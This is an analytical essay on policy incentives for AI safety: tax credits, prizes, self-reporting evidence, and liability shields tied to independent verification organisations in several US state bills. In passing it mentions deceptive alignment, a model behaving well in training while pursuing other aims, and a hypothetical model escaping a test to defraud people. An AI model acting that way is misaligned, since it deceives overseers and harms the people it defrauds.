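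The researchers interpret self-reporting partly as a signal of how well a company controls its operations. Any company can easily adopt a code of conduct, so a regulator learns little from seeing one. Reporting one's own violation is riskier, because it draws attention to the company and commits it to fixing the problem. A company with poor control of its operations should be less willing to take that risk. Inspectors seem to have treated disclosure as a good sign only at facilities that already had clean records, which were also the ones that improved.

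The contrast between the two kinds of facility is less certain than the overall improvement. The difference in their accident results had a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The study doesn't rule out a small improvement at facilities with earlier violations.

Another reason for caution is that facilities report their own accidental releases. A manager who sees fewer inspectors might feel less pressure to report every spill. On the other hand, a company that has just admitted that it failed to file reports is likely to file them more carefully, which would make its later record look worse. As with the Canadian certificates, a new manager could also explain both the disclosure and the improvement.

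Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that companies that disclosed violations improved both their regulatory compliance and their environmental performance, and that this justified lighter enforcement. In a study of 178 chemical plants, however, toxic emissions later followed similar trends at plants that used the Audit Policy and plants that did not, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of reductions. That study used a much smaller sample than Toffel and Short's and measured total emissions, most of which come from normal operations, so both results can be right.

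### Why companies came forward

Companies seem to have reported themselves largely because they feared that an inspector would find the problem first. In an earlier study that Toffel and Short summarise, facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or selected them for extra scrutiny. The EPA sometimes made the threat explicit, as when it invited small steel mills to report violations before it and the states "begin increased inspections".

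*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement encouraged companies to disclose violations. But regulators had already caught the companies in its comparison group, so many of them had probably been inspected too. This makes the comparison a poor test of whether companies that are inspected more often are more likely to disclose violations.

Short and Toffel also studied what happened after companies promised to police themselves, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), using data on industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can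 be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Steady inspection may work better than a one-off threat because a company that expects regular visits has to keep its plant in order, while a threatened company can satisfy the regulator with a single confession.

This is a problem for the EPA, because it rewarded disclosure with fewer inspections. The improvement lasted through the years Toffel and Short studied, but inspectors were still visiting during that time, only less often. A furniture chain in Ohio faces no comparable pressure. No inspector has to visit it before it can use the state's defence, and a court will examine its security programme only if hackers break in and someone sues.

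## Tax credits and prizes for AI safety research

A safe harbour helps a company only if someone sues it. Arbel, the law professor whose 2026 essay argues for rewarding AI companies, prefers rewards that arrive sooner, such as tax credits, government contracts and public honours. These are proposals, so evidence about whether they would work has to come from older credits and prizes, including the ones Arbel cites as models.

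### The proposal and the case for it

Arbel would start with a tax credit for companies that invest in safety research. A second credit would refund businesses perhaps 10% of what they spend on certified AI services. Developers that lead on safety could join an "AI Safety Charter", which would give them priority in federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. A developer that patented a safety method would have to license it to competitors at a modest royalty. The White House would award a safety medal to perhaps three organisations a year, and a body that checks companies' claims would publish a ranking of who solved recognised safety problems first.

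Arbel sees a political advantage in a tax credit because a senator can vote for it without voting to restrict American companies in their competition with China. Arbel also thinks nobody yet knows enough to write good safety rules. Research funded now would produce safety measures that later laws could require, and courts could come to expect the practices of leading companies from everyone as "reasonable care". Even a small credit could help a company's safety staff get the next team of engineers assigned to their work. If the rewards achieve little, the government can still regulate.

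The political argument is unproven so far. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (March 2025) reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would press Republicans to put a similar credit in that year's budget package. Arbel was still arguing for one 13 months later. Arbel also says that tax credits impose no compliance costs, but that is true only if nobody checks companies' claims carefully, since documenting research and admitting auditors costs money.

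### Telling safety research from other research

Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal-Cohen develop the credit in a law review article, *Racing to Safety*. They estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, reviewed a 2025 draft of the article. According to that review, the credit would cover spending such as alignment research (getting models to behave as intended), tests of whether attackers can misuse a model, and work on explaining how models reach their decisions. The tax authorities would start with broad categories and refine them later.

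The same work often makes a model both safer and more useful. For example, developers commonly train models on people's judgements of their answers. This teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to follow ordinary instructions, which makes it a better product. A developer could honestly call the work either safety research or product development. An accountant can confirm that the company spent $5 million on it but can't determine which description is right.

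Arbel says the article designs its attestation and audit mechanisms around this problem. According to a summary on Arbel's website of the draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), the Internal Revenue Service would build on its experience of reviewing research credits, require detailed safety documentation and use industry benchmarks. The draft also proposed tax surcharges for preventable risks, and would take credits back from a company whose system later had a serious safety failure. The penalties would pay for independent safety research. According to Narotzki, the draft acknowledged that genuine safety efforts are hard to tell from superficial ones, and that tax officials may lack the expertise.

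The threat of taking credits back is useful because a company that faked its safety work would risk losing the money. But credits would be taken back only after a visible failure, so a company that relabelled its research as safety work and happened to avoid one would keep all the money. Penalties would also revive the industry opposition that rewards were supposed to avoid.

### A 25% credit with a threshold

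Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit that would expire after ten years. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on safety research than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public safety framework. Publication is a good condition because outside researchers could judge whether the work was really about safety, although developers could redact sensitive parts. But the proposal defines safety research very broadly. Its eight areas include data privacy and how people and AI work together, which most companies selling AI products would work on anyway.

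The value of a tax incentive depends on whether it is a credit or an exemption. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel imagines a developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and so receives $10 million, which Haykel describes as income exempt from tax. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, that exemption would save the developer only $2.1 million, whereas a true credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million.

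A true credit on those terms would create a sharp threshold. A developer that spent $40 million two years in a row would get nothing. If it reported $40.1 million in the second year, it would get just over $10 million, so it could gain that much by relabelling $100,000 of other work as safety research. It could also gain by changing when it spends. A developer that alternated between $20 million and $60 million would collect $15 million every two years, while one that spent the same total at a steady $40 million a year would collect nothing.

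Growing companies would meet the threshold without any special effort. If a developer's total research budget doubled from $2 billion to $4 billion and its safety spending rose from $40 million to $41 million, it would qualify even though safety's share of the budget had nearly halved. A threshold based on that share would be harder to meet through growth alone.

### How Chinese firms relabelled their expenses

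China's large-scale InnoCom programme cuts a firm's profit tax to 15% if the firm spends a large enough share of its revenue on research and meets other conditions, such as employing graduates. After a reform in 2008, the ordinary tax rate was 25% and the research threshold was 6% of sales for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. A large firm with sales of 1 billion yuan and profits of 100 million could therefore save 10 million in tax by spending 1 million more on research to raise its share from 2.9% to 3%.

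Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year. In 2011, firms bunched at the research-spending threshold that qualified firms of their size for the tax cut, and not at the thresholds for the other two size groups. Large foreign-owned firms, which had other tax breaks before the reform, began to bunch at their 3% threshold only after losing them, so the tax cut is the likely cause. They estimate that it raised reported research by 10% among small firms near the threshold, 17% among medium firms and 25% among large ones.

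Only part of the increase in reported research spending was real. Chinese accounting rules treat research as an administrative expense, alongside office salaries and business travel. At each threshold, other administrative expenses dropped abruptly. Among large firms, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Many firms had apparently reported office costs as research.

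Chen and colleagues then fitted a model of firms' choices to the data for large firms. They estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research on average, ranging from 4.3% at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3% at the ninetieth. Firms with few good research opportunities relabelled the most. Part of the drop in other expenses may have been genuine, for example if firms cut office costs to pay for research, but allowing for this did not change the main results.

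The programme still produced new research, and the median firm that responded to it increased its real research by 16.4%. A bigger tax cut would have produced more real research but also a larger share of relabelling. In one simulation with a 6% threshold, lowering the preferential tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points. In the two-effort model, too, raising the reward can make presentation more attractive than safety.

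American tax inspectors may be harder to fool than Chinese ones were in 2011, and they could examine every claim because there are only a few large AI developers to check. Chen and colleagues found that a threshold can outperform an ordinary credit where relabelling is common, because inspectors can concentrate on fewer firms. But an AI developer would only have to describe one kind of research as another, which is much harder to disprove than a Chinese manufacturer's claim that travel costs were research.

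### The price of a dollar of new safety work

Suppose a developer already spends $40 million a year on safety research. With a 25% tax credit, it reports $60 million, but some of the extra $20 million is capability research relabelled as safety research. A credit on all reported spending costs the government $15 million, while a credit on only the increase costs $5 million. The third row assumes that 24% of all reported spending is relabelled, which is roughly the Chinese average.

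| Relabelled work | New safety work | Cost per new dollar, credit on all spending | Cost per new dollar, credit on the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 million | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| $10 million | $10 million | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| $14.5 million | $5.5 million | $2.73 | $0.91 |
| $20 million | $0 | No new work | No new work |

If half the increase in a developer's reported safety spending is relabelled from other work, the government pays twice as much for each dollar of new safety work. It could instead give a university a $1 grant for $1 of new research. Once the developer relabels more than $5 million, a credit on all safety spending costs the government more per dollar of new research than the grant does. Haykel would still pay developers, on the grounds that they have the most expertise and the best access to advanced models.

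A credit on the increase in spending is cheaper in every row with any new work, but it gives developers a weaker incentive. If last year's spending sets the baseline, an extra dollar earns 25 cents this year but raises next year's baseline, which can reduce next year's credit by 25 cents. Congress could avoid this by fixing the baseline at what each developer spent before the credit began.

Either way, the developer receives money that it can spend on anything. If it relabels all $20 million, the government may end up paying for more powerful models.

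### Orphan drugs

Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a tax credit for testing treatments for rare diseases. Hundreds of these drugs won approval in the following decades. The companies already had plenty of money, so Arbel argues that the credit redirected it toward rare diseases, as a safety credit would redirect AI companies' money toward safety research.

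The number of approvals does not show how much of the increase the credit caused. Advances in genetics made many rare diseases easier to treat. The Act also gave a successful company seven years in which regulators would not normally approve the same drug from a competitor for the same disease. This exclusivity let companies charge high prices and may have been worth more than the credit. An AI developer with a safety credit would get no comparable exclusivity.

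Rare diseases are also easier to define than safety research. A disease generally qualifies if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug is eligible. Even so, companies have a reason to divide common diseases into rare ones. If 500,000 people have a type of cancer and 90,000 of them have a particular mutation, a company could seek orphan status for a drug aimed at the smaller group.

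Limiting a drug to patients with one mutation can be good medicine, because the drug may work only against that mutation. To prevent artificial splits, FDA rules require a medical reason why the drug would be unsuitable for the other patients. An AI developer could similarly label part of its ordinary product development a "safety project", and the IRS would need an equivalent test to prevent this. Drug research also has a clear endpoint, as Narotzki points out. A drug is either approved or not, but safety research can produce years of reports without anyone knowing whether it reduced the risk.

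### Rewards for buyers, contracts and patents

The tax credit for buyers of certified AI is modeled on tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances. Arbel notes that foreign manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for those breaks, so the credit could influence AI developers whom American law does not reach. But AI safety is harder to certify than a refrigerator's electricity use, which a laboratory can measure. Arbel's certificate would cover properties that nobody can reliably measure, such as resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims.

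Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year, far more often than the payment card industry updated its password rules. The early requirements might still be too easy. If every major developer met them, the government would pay them $1 billion for every $10 billion in sales, and the main effect would be to make AI cheaper and increase its use.

Preference in federal contracts would cost less, and an agency can insist on testing a model before buying it. Arbel cites a dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US Department of War as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to leading companies. However, an agency needs to get its work done, so it may prefer the most capable model to the safest one. The proposed charter would also include "streamlined regulatory compliance". If that means fewer checks, it would repeat the main weakness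 of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs.

The patent proposal addresses a different problem, which is that competitors can copy a better safety method for free after its developer has paid for the research. Royalties would return some of that cost. But a competitor could use a patented training method without anyone outside the company noticing, and the royalty would slightly discourage it from using the method. Volvo, which Arbel holds up as a model for AI companies, effectively gave its three-point seat belt to competitors in 1959. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require developers to publish what the tax credit pays for, which would spread safety methods more directly.

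### Who gains when a model becomes safer

Customers will pay for some kinds of safety without any subsidy. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. In the paper's basic model, the developer suffers no direct harm, but it can charge the agencies more for a safer chatbot.

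The developer first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies decide how much training to add with their own data, and finally they compete for customers. With simple values for the exponents in Tsoy's formula, an agency's cost per booking is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + √*n*)

Here *n* is the number of examples in the developer's safety training, and *k* is the number the agency adds. The cost with a perfectly trained model is *a*, and *b* determines how much accidents add to that cost when training is imperfect. The formula uses a square root because general training data are less useful to a travel agency than its own data.

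Competition pushes the agencies to invest in safety, generally more than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little, because its work benefits every agency but it bargains with each one separately and captures only part of the gain. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay it to do more, but separate negotiations do not lead to this.

The agencies also cut back when the developer does more. Suppose each agency wants *k* + √*n* to equal 100. If the developer uses 2,500 examples, it contributes 50 and each agency adds 50. If a subsidy leads the developer to use 6,400, it contributes 80 and each agency adds only 20. The subsidy saves the agencies duplicated work, but the chatbot is no safer. It becomes safer only if the subsidy raises the developer's contribution above 100, where the agencies add nothing. Below that level, the government would have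 to subsidise the agencies instead to make the chatbot safer.

Tsoy finds that audits and fines can also raise safety, without the cost of a subsidy. But they reduce profits, so they could slow AI adoption, and a very strict standard could drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, at public expense.

This comparison assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly and that money spent on safety buys safety, so it leaves out relabelling. If some of a subsidy went to relabelled work, audits and fines would look better, although imperfect audits would also lose some of their advantage. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, for which the case for public money is probably strongest. For example, a travel agency has a reason to pay for a chatbot's accurate advice but little reason to pay for its refusal to help a stranger build a weapon.

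Other economists model developers as racing each other. In the model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, resources a firm spends on moving faster cannot go toward making its systems safer. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model, developed with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, in which developers also divide their spending between safety and performance. A developer in such a race would be especially tempted to relabel its work as safety research, because every dollar it gained could help it get ahead.

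### The Baldrige award and its 820-to-1 ratio

Arbel uses the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award as evidence that honours work. Congress created the award in 1987 to encourage American organisations to improve their quality and productivity. It carries no cash prize, yet Arbel cites an estimate that its benefits are about 820 times its costs. NIST's *Baldrige Program Impacts* presents the same figure as the benefit to the US economy.

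The estimate comes from Link and Scott (2011), in *Economic Evaluation of the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program*. They surveyed the 273 organisations that had applied for the award from 2007 to 2010, and 45 replied. They asked each organisation to imagine that the award's criteria, a published guide to running an organisation well, had never existed. They then asked what it would have cost to become equally good without the criteria, how much less customers would have valued its products, and how much lower its earnings would have been.

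Link and Scott converted the answers into dollars and added 7% for each year up to 2010. They then multiplied the total by 3.563 to represent all 273 applicants and divided the result by the cost of running the programme and applying for the award.

| Benefits counted | Benefits for each $1 of cost |
|---|---|
| Savings from not having to develop other methods | $3 |
| Savings and extra value to customers | $107 |
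| Savings, extra value to customers and higher earnings | $820 |

Most of the ratio of 820 therefore comes from guesses about earnings in a hypothetical scenario. The yearly gain in earnings jumps from $58.5 million in 1990 to $17.3 billion in 1991, probably because of a single very large organisation, and then fades over the next few years. The gains that began in 1991 make up about 84% of all the benefits in the study. Removing them, with nothing else changed, lowers the ratio to about 135.

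Link and Scott call their estimate conservative because they compared the programme's entire cost with the benefits to applicants alone, although many other organisations use the criteria. Leaving out those organisations makes the count of beneficiaries conservative, but it does not make the answers more accurate. The journal version, *On the social value of quality* (2012), gives a range from 351 to 820. Neither figure comes from comparing applicants with similar organisations that did not apply.

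The ratio is also poor evidence of the award's prestige, whatever its true size, because the survey asked about the value of the criteria. An organisation could find the criteria useful without caring about the award. Companies seem to have lost interest in the award. Applications from manufacturers fell from 45 in 1990 to three in 2010, when 54 of the 83 applicants were healthcare organisations. Some manufacturers may have kept using the criteria without applying. If so, the criteria remained useful to them after the award lost its prestige, contrary to Arbel's expectation that the effects of status competition tend to persist.

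### Whether companies can fake prestige

Arbel argues that companies can game a tax credit but that prestige "cannot be easily gamed". The claim about prestige is most convincing for a medal that rewards a published discovery, because other researchers can try the method on their own models, and a company that had exaggerated its results would risk embarrassment.

The argument is weaker for a ranking, or for a medal that honours a whole company. Some sites kept OSHA's safety flag despite misreported injury rates, and some carmakers earned good crash ratings with cars that protected the driver much better than the passenger. AI developers could similarly train their models to do well on the tests used for a ranking. Arbel also acknowledges that many safety benchmarks track general capability, so a developer might rise in the ranking just by building a more powerful model.

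Three medals a year may also be too many to confer much prestige. If only six leading developers competed for them, each would win every other year on average, even if none was safe. The judges could open the competition to universities and small research groups, and withhold medals in years when nobody deserved one. They could also test each nominated method on models the nominee had never seen.

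## Independent verification and liability protection for AI developers

Tax credits and medals reward particular pieces of research. A broader reward would protect a developer from lawsuits over what other people do with its models, if an outside body had approved how the developer manages safety. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out this arrangement for the companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", models. The outside bodies are now known as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Lawmakers in several American states have proposed them, and California enacted a law on them in September 2026.

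### How the bargain works

In Ball's plan, a legislature creates a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry. Each licensed body publishes its own standards for safety and security. A developer can opt in by choosing a body and meeting its standards, and the body audits the developer once a year. While the developer is certified, nobody can sue it for negligence or any other tort over damage that someone else caused by misusing its model.

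Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer, even if the developer had tested its safeguards carelessly. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also doesn't cover claims under other laws, such as consumer protection law, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from a test and defrauds people.

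As with the safe harbours for data security, the shield therefore matters most to a company that was careless, though not grossly so.

Ball argues against leaving AI misuse to the courts. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used, and AI models will have at least as many uses as telephones. Judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases arose. Lawyers would also tend to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the one most to blame.

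The comparison with phone companies is weaker than it looks because many of the industries with such protection are heavily regulated, as Ball acknowledges, while an AI developer could decline Ball's private regulation. Ball also points out that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But that programme pays people who can't easily sue, and Ball's plan includes no fund to replace the claims it takes away.

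### Competing bodies and the race to the most lenient

Ball wants the commission to license several bodies so that they compete. One might specialise in models that anyone can download, another in robotics, and a third might use AI agents to monitor developers continuously. If one body's tests became outdated, a developer could move to a rival with better ones, which the card businesses stuck with an old password rule could not do. Ball took much of the idea from *Regulatory Markets* by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

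A developer may want the cheapest route to the liability shield. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a bill built on the same idea, warned that bodies competing for business have a reason to lower their standards. Gujarat's old audit system had the same weakness. Competition would raise standards only if developers gained more from a strict certificate than from a lenient one. Customers might reward a strict certificate, but both kinds would give the developer the same liability protection.

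Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge each certifying body by how many incidents are caused by models from the developers it certifies. That could work for common harms such as fraud, but catastrophes are too rare for lawmakers to judge the bodies this way.

The main safeguard is that if the commission finds that a body ignored violations, it can revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body certified then loses its liability shield. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a body known for certifying careless ones. The commission also audits and relicenses the bodies periodically, and a body can withdraw a single developer's certificate. To keep the bodies independent, Ball suggests requiring their staff to sell shares in AI companies, or capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

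Ball calls revoking a certifying body's licence a blunt instrument, meant for serious misconduct. It may be too blunt to use, because if one body certified most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. OSHA was slow to remove even single worksites from its recognition scheme after workers died there.

### How California's shield disappeared

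California's SB 813 originally proposed a similar exchange. Senator McNerney's office said when it announced the bill in 2025 that the standards would be voluntary, but developers who met them would be eligible for legal protection. The March 2025 version went further than Ball's plan, because a certificate gave everyone involved, including companies that used the model, a defence against claims for injury and property damage unless they had harmed someone intentionally.

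The Senate committee's analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars kills a pedestrian, the family cannot recover damages from the company or the developer. Companies would also have a reason not to look for dangers, since it is hard to prove that someone intended a harm they had avoided learning about. The committee expected a "check-the-box" approach, with little reason to do more than the certificate required.

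A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought AI was changing too fast for ordinary agencies to regulate. Consumer lawyers replied that companies could already tell a court they had followed good standards, and that victims should not lose their rights if the standards were bad. Business groups also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" too vague, and the trade group TechNet preferred existing international standards.

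Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. It told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify as certifiers and that it was one of them. It therefore had an interest in the bill's success, although others supported the idea for their own reasons.

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. An injured person could rebut it with evidence, which most people with a serious negligence claim would need anyway. A later version of the bill dropped the presumption too, according to the successive bill texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

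The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft of the bill in which the reward was mainly recognition. A state commission would write two levels of standards, one for complying with the law and an advanced one for exceeding it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked the advanced level because it would give developers a credible way to show that they did more than the minimum. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both levels.

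### What the signed laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. No liability shield remained in the final text. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can present its audit to the jury, and the injured person can argue that the audit was poor. The clause probably changes little, because the consumer lawyers thought courts could already consider such evidence.

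The software industry still thought the clause went too far. The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter from a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that companies would feel pressure to buy audits in case someone sued them. It also objected that the bill did not explain how a standard would become "identified". Under the signed law, failing to comply with a standard does not by itself make a company liable. The group had wanted the same assurance for companies that chose not to be audited.

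By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs enough experts and is independent of the companies it assesses. Developers do not have to hire an IVO.

An independent verification organization (IVO) can take payment from the developer it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but the developer can still replace a strict IVO with a more lenient one the following year.

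IVOs must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report, starting no earlier than 12 months after designation. The report summarises the IVO's methods and any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It does not have to include how many systems the IVO assessed or how many failed, so an IVO that approved every client could file a complete report without revealing that it had done so.

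AB 1405 regulates AI auditors more widely. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors can sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. They cannot audit their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the audited work as the company's employee. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The signed law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.

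An auditor must describe the limits of each audit, including any information it could not obtain. This rule is valuable because it lets readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. But the auditor need only give the report to the company it audited, and neither law requires the company to publish it or to give the auditor any particular access. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry for misconduct, after a warning and a chance to fix the problem.

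### Stronger protection in Ohio and Minnesota

Two bills outside California kept the liability protection. Ohio's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, creates a presumption against liability if a licensed IVO had verified the model for the type of risk that caused the injury. Verification by an IVO licensed only for cyberattack risks would not protect a developer from claims over biological weapons. California's 2025 versions lacked this sensible limit.

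Ohio's presumption is far stronger than the one California considered. The injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases, of listed misconduct, which includes recklessness, misleading the IVO, hiding newly discovered risks and failing to make corrections that the IVO ordered. The person would also have to prove that this misconduct led to the injury. Ordinary negligence is not on the list, so a developer that was negligent but told its IVO everything it knew could still win.

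The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), introduced in March, has a similar presumption but doesn't list ways to overcome it. Courts would have to decide how strong the presumption is.

| Proposal | Protection | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework, 2025 | No tort liability for misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Defence for anyone sued over a certified model | Intentional misconduct |
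| California SB 813, after April 2025 changes | Presumption that the developer took due care | Contrary evidence that the court accepts |
| Ohio HB 628, as introduced | Presumption against liability for verified risks | Clear and convincing evidence of listed misconduct that led to the injury |
| Minnesota SF 4636, as introduced | Presumption against liability for verified risks | Not specified |
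| California SB 813, as signed | None | n/a |

Ohio's bill does more than California's law to make IVOs accountable. An applicant must propose measurable outcomes for each risk, with baselines and targets. Once licensed, an IVO must report each year which models it verified, the combined results of its assessments and whether developers made the corrections it ordered. The attorney general must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified causes material harm of the type the IVO was meant to prevent, but can first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem.

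Revoking a lenient IVO's licence after a disaster might not help the people already hurt. The presumption depends on whether a licensed IVO had verified the model at the time of the injury, so the victims would still face it.

Virginia's bill would originally have created IVO licences, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). The version that became law, Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, instead directed a legislative commission to report on the idea by 1 November 2026. Fathom (2026) welcomed the law as the first state legislation to advance the IVO model and reported votes of 84–14 and 40–0. The commission must consider whether anyone can measure AI's risks well enough to set a standard. Under Ohio's bill, each IVO would propose a standard for the attorney general to approve.

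### What a serious audit needs

An IVO's assessments can only be as good as the information it can access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines an audit of a leading developer as outside verification of its safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

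This scale would make a liability shield easier to design, because a law could require a particular level. Without that requirement, a certificate based on a week of interviews could bring the same protection as one based on months of testing. The higher levels would be expensive, and auditors do not yet have established methods for reliably detecting deception by a company that controls the computers, records and staff.

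The Assembly committee's analysis summarises the terms Anthropic has proposed for compulsory evaluations. An evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and get reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish its own view of the risks, and the developer could restrict publication only to protect confidential information. Anthropic also suggests paying for evaluations with government money or a pooled fund, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. The rules would cover Anthropic itself, but its proposal would give evaluators much more than California's laws do.

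Few auditors could do this work today. In a letter quoted by the same committee, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing sector "virtually non-existent". A liability shield introduced before good auditors existed would reward companies for whatever audits they could buy.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. It offers them no liability protection in return. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the governor signed the law in July 2026 and the audits start in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law.

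The auditors have a right to all the materials they reasonably need. They report on whether the developer substantially complied with the law, where it fell short and how well its internal controls work. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can see the full reports, and developers must publish summaries. A developer can look for a more lenient auditor, but unlike under a voluntary scheme, it can't avoid audits.

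The way auditors are chosen is still a weakness, and so is the audit's scope. An auditor who checks only compliance could pass a developer that follows an undemanding framework. The Great American AI Act, a federal proposal that two members of Congress released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would address the scope problem more directly. Licensed IVOs would also judge whether each developer's framework was adequate, and a federal centre would review the results. A compulsory system can therefore use IVOs without offering developers a liability shield.

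### Easier compliance in Europe and insurance based on audits

The European Union already offers AI developers a smaller reward than liability protection for a voluntary commitment. Its AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Companies can show that they meet those duties by signing and following the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that don't sign must show compliance in another adequate way. The European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty, and can take their commitments into account when setting fines.

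This resembles the safe harbours that name a recognised standard, but it does not remove any duties or reduce victims' rights. If the code proves too weak, the Commission can still enforce the Act. The code also normally requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could become a loophole while auditors are scarce. Even with this reward, Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

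Insurance is another possible reward, since a company that passes an audit may get cover that others cannot, or pay less for it. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses each tool before covering it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. Many ordinary policies may stop covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. A business whose general policy has such an exclusion has more reason to buy separate cover and accept the audit that comes with it.

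An insurer that pays claims has a stronger interest in a strict audit than an IVO that only collects a fee. But this interest ends at the policy's limit, because an insurer that will pay at most $50 million loses the same amount in a $50 million accident as in a $10 billion disaster. The new insurance products also mainly cover businesses that use AI, whose chatbots and agents make ordinary mistakes often enough for insurers to learn from them. These products give frontier developers much less reason to prevent a catastrophe.

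### The cheapest route to the shield

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of a disaster in which someone misuses its model and victims win $1 billion. Its expected damages are $20 million a year. For $8 million a year, it could halve the risk by monitoring users better and testing its safeguards more thoroughly. Assume a jury would blame the developer after a disaster even if it had done this work, which is roughly what Ball fears.

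Two licensed bodies offer full liability protection. The strict one charges $2 million and requires the extra safety work. The lenient one accepts a set of policies and a presentation, at a total cost of $2 million.

| Choice | Safety work and certification | Expected damages | Total yearly cost | Yearly risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate, no extra work | $0 | $20 million | $20 million | 2% |
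| No certificate, extra work | $8 million | $10 million | $18 million | 1% |
| Strict body | $10 million | $0 | $10 million | 1% |
| Lenient body | $2 million | $0 | $2 million | 2% |

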